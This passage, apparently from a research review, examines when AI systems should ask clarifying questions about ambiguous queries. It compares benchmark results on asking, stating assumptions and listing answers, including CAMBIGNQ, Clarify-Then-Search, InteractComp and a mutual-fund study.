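Telling models to ask whenever they think a question is ambiguous would create the opposite problem, since most of Su and Cardie's models saw ambiguity in too many clear questions. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, and a model flags 70% of the ambiguous ones and 50% of the clear ones. It interrupts users 600 times, and 250 of those interruptions are pointless. Whether the other 350 make up for them depends on the readings and the replies:

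| Ambiguous questions | Extra correct answers | Highest acceptable cost per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Split 60/40, every user can reply | 140 | 0.23 |
| Split 60/40, 60% of users cannot reply | 56 | 0.09 |
| Split 90/10, 60% of users cannot reply | 14 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the system interrupts people about 43 times for each additional correct answer. This ratio partly justifies the models' tendency not to ask, at least on questions with a strong default reading.

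Some clarifying questions that seem needless may be reasonable, because AmbigNQ's annotators missed some readings, and a question with one listed answer may have two. Tang and colleagues checked and corrected 100 questions by hand, mostly from AmbigQA, and their method did considerably better on that set than on the standard one. They attribute the difference to errors in the original labels.

### Training models to ask

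Su and Cardie attribute the low rate of clarifying questions to training that rewards replies people rate as helpful. A rater who sees a direct answer beside a clarifying question may well prefer the answer. They don't test this explanation in their experiments, but it would account for models that detect ambiguity when told to look for it and otherwise ignore it.

Two training methods from 2025, which Tang and colleagues describe briefly, try to change this behaviour. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues train models on multi-turn conversations to teach them when to ask and when to answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi teach a model the same choice by simulating the turns that would follow each possible response. Looking ahead makes sense under the decision rule, because a clarifying question has no value until the user has replied and the system has answered.

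What a model learns this way depends on the simulated user. If that user always knows the intended reading, asking about a 60/40 question appears to gain 0.40, and training will favour asking whenever the penalty for interrupting is smaller than that. If 60% of real users were unable to reply, the gain would be only 0.16. With a penalty of 0.25 per interruption, the trained model would still ask, and each question would leave users worse off by 0.09 on average. Simulated users who sometimes reply "I don't know" would reduce this bias, provided they do so about as often as real people.

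Ambiguity labels are also a poor training target. Zhang, Knox and Choi compare their model's decisions with such labels, which show that a question has several readings but not how many people intend each one. A model that matched the labels perfectly would ask for clarification on every ambiguous question, even when nine out of ten users wanted the obvious answer.

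## How much of the lost accuracy does asking recover?

A clarifying question helps only if the system asks about the right thing, the user can reply, and the system uses the reply. Most tests of the whole process use a simulated user. In most of these tests, systems that were allowed to ask recovered a small part of the accuracy they had lost because of the missing detail.

### CAMBIGNQ, an early attempt

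In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) added a clarifying question to each of 5,654 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ. InstructGPT drafted the clarifying questions, and student editors changed about 72% of them. For example, "Who is Catch Me If You Can based on?" is paired with "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?" The researchers used the dataset, CAMBIGNQ, to test small models, now long out of date, on three tasks.

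The first task was to detect whether a question is ambiguous. The best classifier had an F1 of 61.3 for flagging the ambiguous ones. This is weak because about half of the questions in the evaluation were ambiguous, so a program that flagged every question would have scored roughly 65.

The second task was to write the clarifying question. The F1 of 25.1 on this task measures how much the wording of the system's options overlaps with that of the editors' options, and this measure is sometimes too strict. For a question about the current chairman of the African Union Commission, a system offered "2017, or 2012" and the editors had "4th, 3rd, or 2nd". The system earned no credit, although the fourth and third chairmen took office in those years. But the systems did leave out readings, offering two options on average while the editors listed about three.

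For the third task, the system added each option to the original question and answered every version. The F1 of 40.5 measures how well these answers matched the stored ones on questions already known to be ambiguous. When the classifier had to find those questions first, the best score was 27.3. The systems also tended to give the same answer to different options. When clarifying questions had 3.7 options on average, the systems gave only 2.5 different answers, so some users would have picked one reading and received the answer to another.

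None of these scores measures how much a user gains from being asked, because Lee, Kim and colleagues did not also have the same system answer the questions without clarification. The best AmbigQA system of 2020 scored 26.0% on ambiguous questions by listing answers without asking. But that score required complete matches, while CAMBIGNQ gives partial credit, so the difference between the two scores would not measure the gain from asking.

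### One to three questions before a search

In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared results with and without asking. They started from real queries to the Chinese search engine Baidu, chose 518 for which clarification should matter, and removed details such as the date, region or criterion. In their illustration, "best universities for AI in Europe for master's study" becomes "best universities for AI".

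A language model is given only the shortened query and writes one to three clarifying questions. A simulated user has the full query but may reveal only what each question asks for, and must reply "unknown" if the full query doesn't contain it. Another program then rewrites the shortened query using only these replies. If the model asks only "Which region?" and the user replies "Europe", the new query can mention Europe but not master's study, which the model didn't ask about. WebDancer, a search agent, then searches the web with the new query and writes an answer.

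For the reference, the researchers ran WebDancer once on the full query and extracted the separate facts that it found, each with a weight *w* from 1 to 3. A later answer earns *s* = 1 for a fact it states completely, 0.5 if it leaves out an important qualifier, and 0 otherwise:

score = 100 × Σ ws / Σ w.

WebDancer scored 19.4 on the shortened queries with no clarification. The table shows its average score when each of seven models asked the clarifying questions. Newer models have since overtaken all seven.

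| Model that wrote the questions | One question | Two | Three | "Unknown" replies to a single question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.1 | 70% |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 23.5 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 22.7 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 62% |

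Every model's questions helped on average. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's one-question gain is 5.6 to 8.6 points. But much of the benefit went to a minority of queries. For the four models with the lowest one-question scores, the median stayed close to its starting value of 20.5, while the 90th percentile rose from 35.3 to between 46 and 50.

The simulated user had no answer to 60% to 70% of single questions. Questions purely about region got "unknown" replies most often, 75% to 87% of the time, and about half of Gemini's questions concerned region. The missing answers are partly due to the rules of the test, since a person who searches without naming a city usually knows which city they are in and could say so. But their reply might not have raised the score, because the reference facts came from a query with no city in it.

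Getting an informative reply also doesn't ensure a better score. When GPT-5.2 asked one question, it got no information 62% of the time. When it asked three, that fell to 19%, yet its score hardly changed. When ERNIE asked three, every reply was "unknown" for 39% of queries, but it still scored highest. Huang, Xu and colleagues suggest that extra questions help mainly by making at least one usable reply more likely. These two models' results don't fit that explanation well, and what the reply is about presumably matters more. ERNIE may also have had an advantage, because it played the user, rewrote the queries, extracted the reference facts and judged the answers.

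The size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. With ERNIE as judge, one question from GPT-5.2 added 7.0 points. The same answers gained 2.1 points with a GPT model as judge (27.7 to 29.8) and 2.4 with a Claude model (32.2 to 34.6). All three judges ranked GPT-5.2's questions above ERNIE's, and both above no questions, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain.

Calculating what share of the loss these gains recover would require a second run of WebDancer on the full queries. That run would not find exactly the same facts again, so it would score below 100, but the paper doesn't report by how much. The best gain of 8.9 points would be 43% of the loss if the second run scored 40, and 15% if it scored 80. Since no score can exceed 100, the share is at least 11% by the main judge's scores.

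### Is the difficulty in asking or in knowing?

Other benchmarks do report a score with the missing detail supplied, so the share can be calculated:

share recovered = (score when free to ask − score without asking) / (score with the detail supplied − score without asking).

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has 210 questions that each fit both a little-known answer and a popular one. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile and the other side tries to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport, but the description also fits baseball. The agent can search the web, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, or answer. For the Hornussen question, the simulated user has notes that describe the puck and the wooden boards that defenders use to stop it.

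FinInteract's questions about company accounts work in a similar way. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 200 AmbigQA questions. The models in the table could use retrieved text on the first two benchmarks but answered the AmbigQA questions from memory. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

| Benchmark | Model | Without asking | Free to ask | Detail supplied | Share recovered |
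|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InteractComp | GPT-5 | 9.5% | 13.7% | 67.9% | 7% |
| InteractComp | OpenAI o3 | 8.8% | 10.0% | 71.5% | 2% |
| FinInteract | GPT-5 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 95.4% | 16% |
| FinInteract | GPT-4o | 12.1% | 4.6% | 93.1% | Below zero |
| FinInteract | Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8% | 28.9% | 91.9% | Below zero |
| AmbigQA | GPT-4o | 39.0% | 43.0% | 68.5% | 14% |
| AmbigQA | GPT-4o mini | 31.5% | 43.5% | 49.5% | 67% |

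On InteractComp and FinInteract, these models got most questions right once they had the missing detail, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. It mattered much more on AmbigQA.

Most of GPT-4o mini's 67% recovery came from fewer outright errors, and the paper does not explain why these fell. When the model could ask, the share of its answers that were valid on at least one reading rose from 72.5% to 81.0%. Subtracting the answers that fit the intended reading leaves the valid answers to a wrong reading, which fell only from 41.0% to 37.5%, compared with 19.0% when the model was told the reading. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 5 of the 200 questions and gained 8 correct answers, so asking can't account for all of its improvement either.

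Some models fail because they rarely ask. On a sample of 50 InteractComp questions, GPT-5 averaged fewer than two clarifying questions even when it had 20 rounds, and it answered 20% correctly. When Deng and colleagues required at least eight clarifying questions, it answered 40% correctly. GPT-5 also did better on the full benchmark without a search tool (25.2%) than with one (13.7%), perhaps because it spent rounds searching when only the user had the information. It usually erred by answering after little or no interaction. Claude Sonnet 4 more often asked and searched but still settled on the wrong candidate, and requiring more questions raised its accuracy only to 18%.

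Other models ask but don't use the reply. GPT-4o asked a question in 99% of FinInteract cases, but in 87% of its errors it ended without committing to an answer, for example by requesting the exact period after the simulated user had already responded. Forcing GPT-5 to ask four questions on this benchmark lowered its accuracy from 20.2% to 1.5%. In a 50-question pilot with newer models, permission to ask raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 6% to 30% but lowered GPT-5.6's from 36% to 30%, while Claude Sonnet 5's went from 46% to 44%.

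Both benchmarks probably exaggerate how much accuracy there is to recover. Deng and colleagues revised any question that at least two of three models could answer without interaction, which removes the cases where a sensible default works. Their hidden notes also contain several new clues about the answer, whereas a person clarifying a query might add one date. On FinInteract, two finance-trained people answered 50 questions, asking one yes-or-no question before each answer, and got 30% right. The passage they were given contained both candidate figures, so choosing between the two at random would have scored about 50%. Their lower score probably means that some of the answers marked as "intended" are ones few users would have in mind.

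### How far do simulated users resemble people?

Deng and colleagues compared 100 replies from GPT-4o, their simulated user, with those of two people who answered the same clarifying questions. Agreement was fairly good, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both people had read the hidden notes, so the check shows that GPT-4o answers from the notes about as a person would, but not whether someone who typed the question would know what the notes contain. The researchers call simulated feedback an approximation of real interaction.

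*Clarify-Then-Search* has a similar limit. When another company's model replaced the one playing the user, the two agreed 87% to 89% of the time on whether a question had an answer. The "unknown" rates are therefore reproducible, but the programs all followed the same instructions. A real user might give more or less information than those instructions call for. Asked "Which region?", one person might say "Europe, for a master's", adding a detail the simulated user had to withhold. Another might not have decided on a region or, like the people Taylor and Belkin described, might not know the alternatives.

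Simulated users also never lose patience. When ERNIE asked three questions, the simulated user could answer only 0.85 of them on average, and the score of 28.3 includes no penalty for the unanswered questions. A real person who has said "I don't know" twice might ignore the third question or leave, which these benchmarks can't record.

Real users' reworded queries give some evidence of what people can add later. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of queries from three junior researchers using DR Tulu, an agent that searches the literature and writes a report. The participants reworded a query whenever the report was unsatisfactory. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query added information. Of those 176 first queries, 45% had left out a limit such as a time period or population, 37% a precise technical term, and 33%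 a preference about the answer.

So these users could often supply what was missing, at least after reading a report, but it is less clear that they could have done so beforehand. Someone who learned the technical term from the report could not have answered a clarifying question about it before reading it. The sample is also tiny and contains only queries that went badly the first time.

### Stating an assumption instead

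A system can also choose an interpretation, state it, and let the user correct it. Wen and colleagues looked at how often research agents do this. They removed the same three kinds of detail from queries in existing benchmarks and graded the agents' reports against the original, complete queries. The table shows results on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, with all three kinds removed.

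| Agent | Score, complete query | Score, details removed | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1 | 29.4 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61.0 | 21.5 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0 | 33.4 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The reports lost more than half of their score, and most gave no sign that anything was missing. On the two other benchmarks, where the researchers could check citations, the cited sources supported the reports' claims about as often as before. A user would therefore see a well-sourced report on a slightly different subject. One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. Other omissions did no harm. For example, removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question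 about treating eczema left a perfect score unchanged.

In three of four conditions, reports lost more quality when agents stated an assumption than when they ignored the gap. This is poor evidence against stating assumptions because, as Wen and colleagues point out, agents are more likely to notice a large gap, and a large gap also does more damage. A fair test would randomly assign the same queries to agents told to state an assumption and agents told not to. The study also can't show how much asking would have recovered, because no one answered the agents' questions.

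*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) compared these behaviours on questions about Indian mutual funds. The same fund has a "Direct" and a "Regular" version with different fees, and over three years one returned 14.72% a year and the other 13.97%. The researchers recommend that the system use what it already knows about the investor. If it knows nothing relevant, it should state the basis of its answer and name the alternatives. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer.

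The tested models often did not ask for clarification when the data were unclear. In one test, each model received a single, vaguely labelled figure. Three older models asked the user about it in only 1 of 162 answers. GPT-4.1, for example, was told that the "growth" of equity funds was 84,955 and reported this as the net inflow of money. The figure was actually the change in total assets, which was 2.9 times the net inflow. In the 126 answers where the figure was not the one requested, the three models were wrong 96 times. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, was wrong 38 times and mostly pointed out the problem or asked.

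Yadav and colleagues instructed a small open-weight model to check whether the data matched the question before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. Even when the data were clearly labelled and no question was needed, the model asked in 21 of 53 cases. The researchers calculate that the check is the best policy only if a needless question is between half as bad as a wrong answer and about as bad. If it is less bad than that, the system might as well always ask, and if it is worse, the system should answer without the check.

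Sometimes the system can look up the missing detail. In another test, the amount an investor would receive depended on their tax status or earlier gains, which were in records the agent could open. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash opened them without being told to and were right in all 20 runs. Looking up the detail works for facts about the user that are on file, but it can't settle which of two films the user means.

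Whether a system should ask or assume also depends on how long a wrong answer takes to correct. The value-of-asking rule still applies, with both options now measured in the user's time. Suppose replying to a clarifying question takes five seconds. If a one-line fact takes ten seconds to read and correct, a 60/40 split between two interpretations means that assuming loses four seconds on average, so the system should answer and state its assumption. If a research report takes ten minutes, even a 90/10 split means that assuming loses a minute on average, so the system should ask. This calculation only holds if users notice the assumption. They can easily see it in "8,804,190 (2020 census)", but may miss it in the third paragraph of a report.

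### Listing the answers instead

A system that gives a short list of labelled answers doesn't have to guess which reading the user meant or make the user wait while it asks. Long answers that explain every reading have their own problems, but one sentence is enough to cover the two *Scarface* films. In one preference test, three people compared the approaches for each of 100 ambiguous AmbigNQ questions. All three preferred a clarifying question for 23 questions and a full list of answers for 5, each of which had at most three readings. However, they were judging other people's questions and did not have to wait for an answer they needed.

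Newer models can produce such lists reliably when they are given the alternatives. When Yadav and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol a table with both versions of each fund, both models named the detail missing from the user's question in every answer that could be scored. But across all the models, 130 of the 145 answers that gave both versions started with whichever version was in the table's first column. A reader who stops at the first figure would get a default set by the table's layout, though the researchers did not test whether readers do that.
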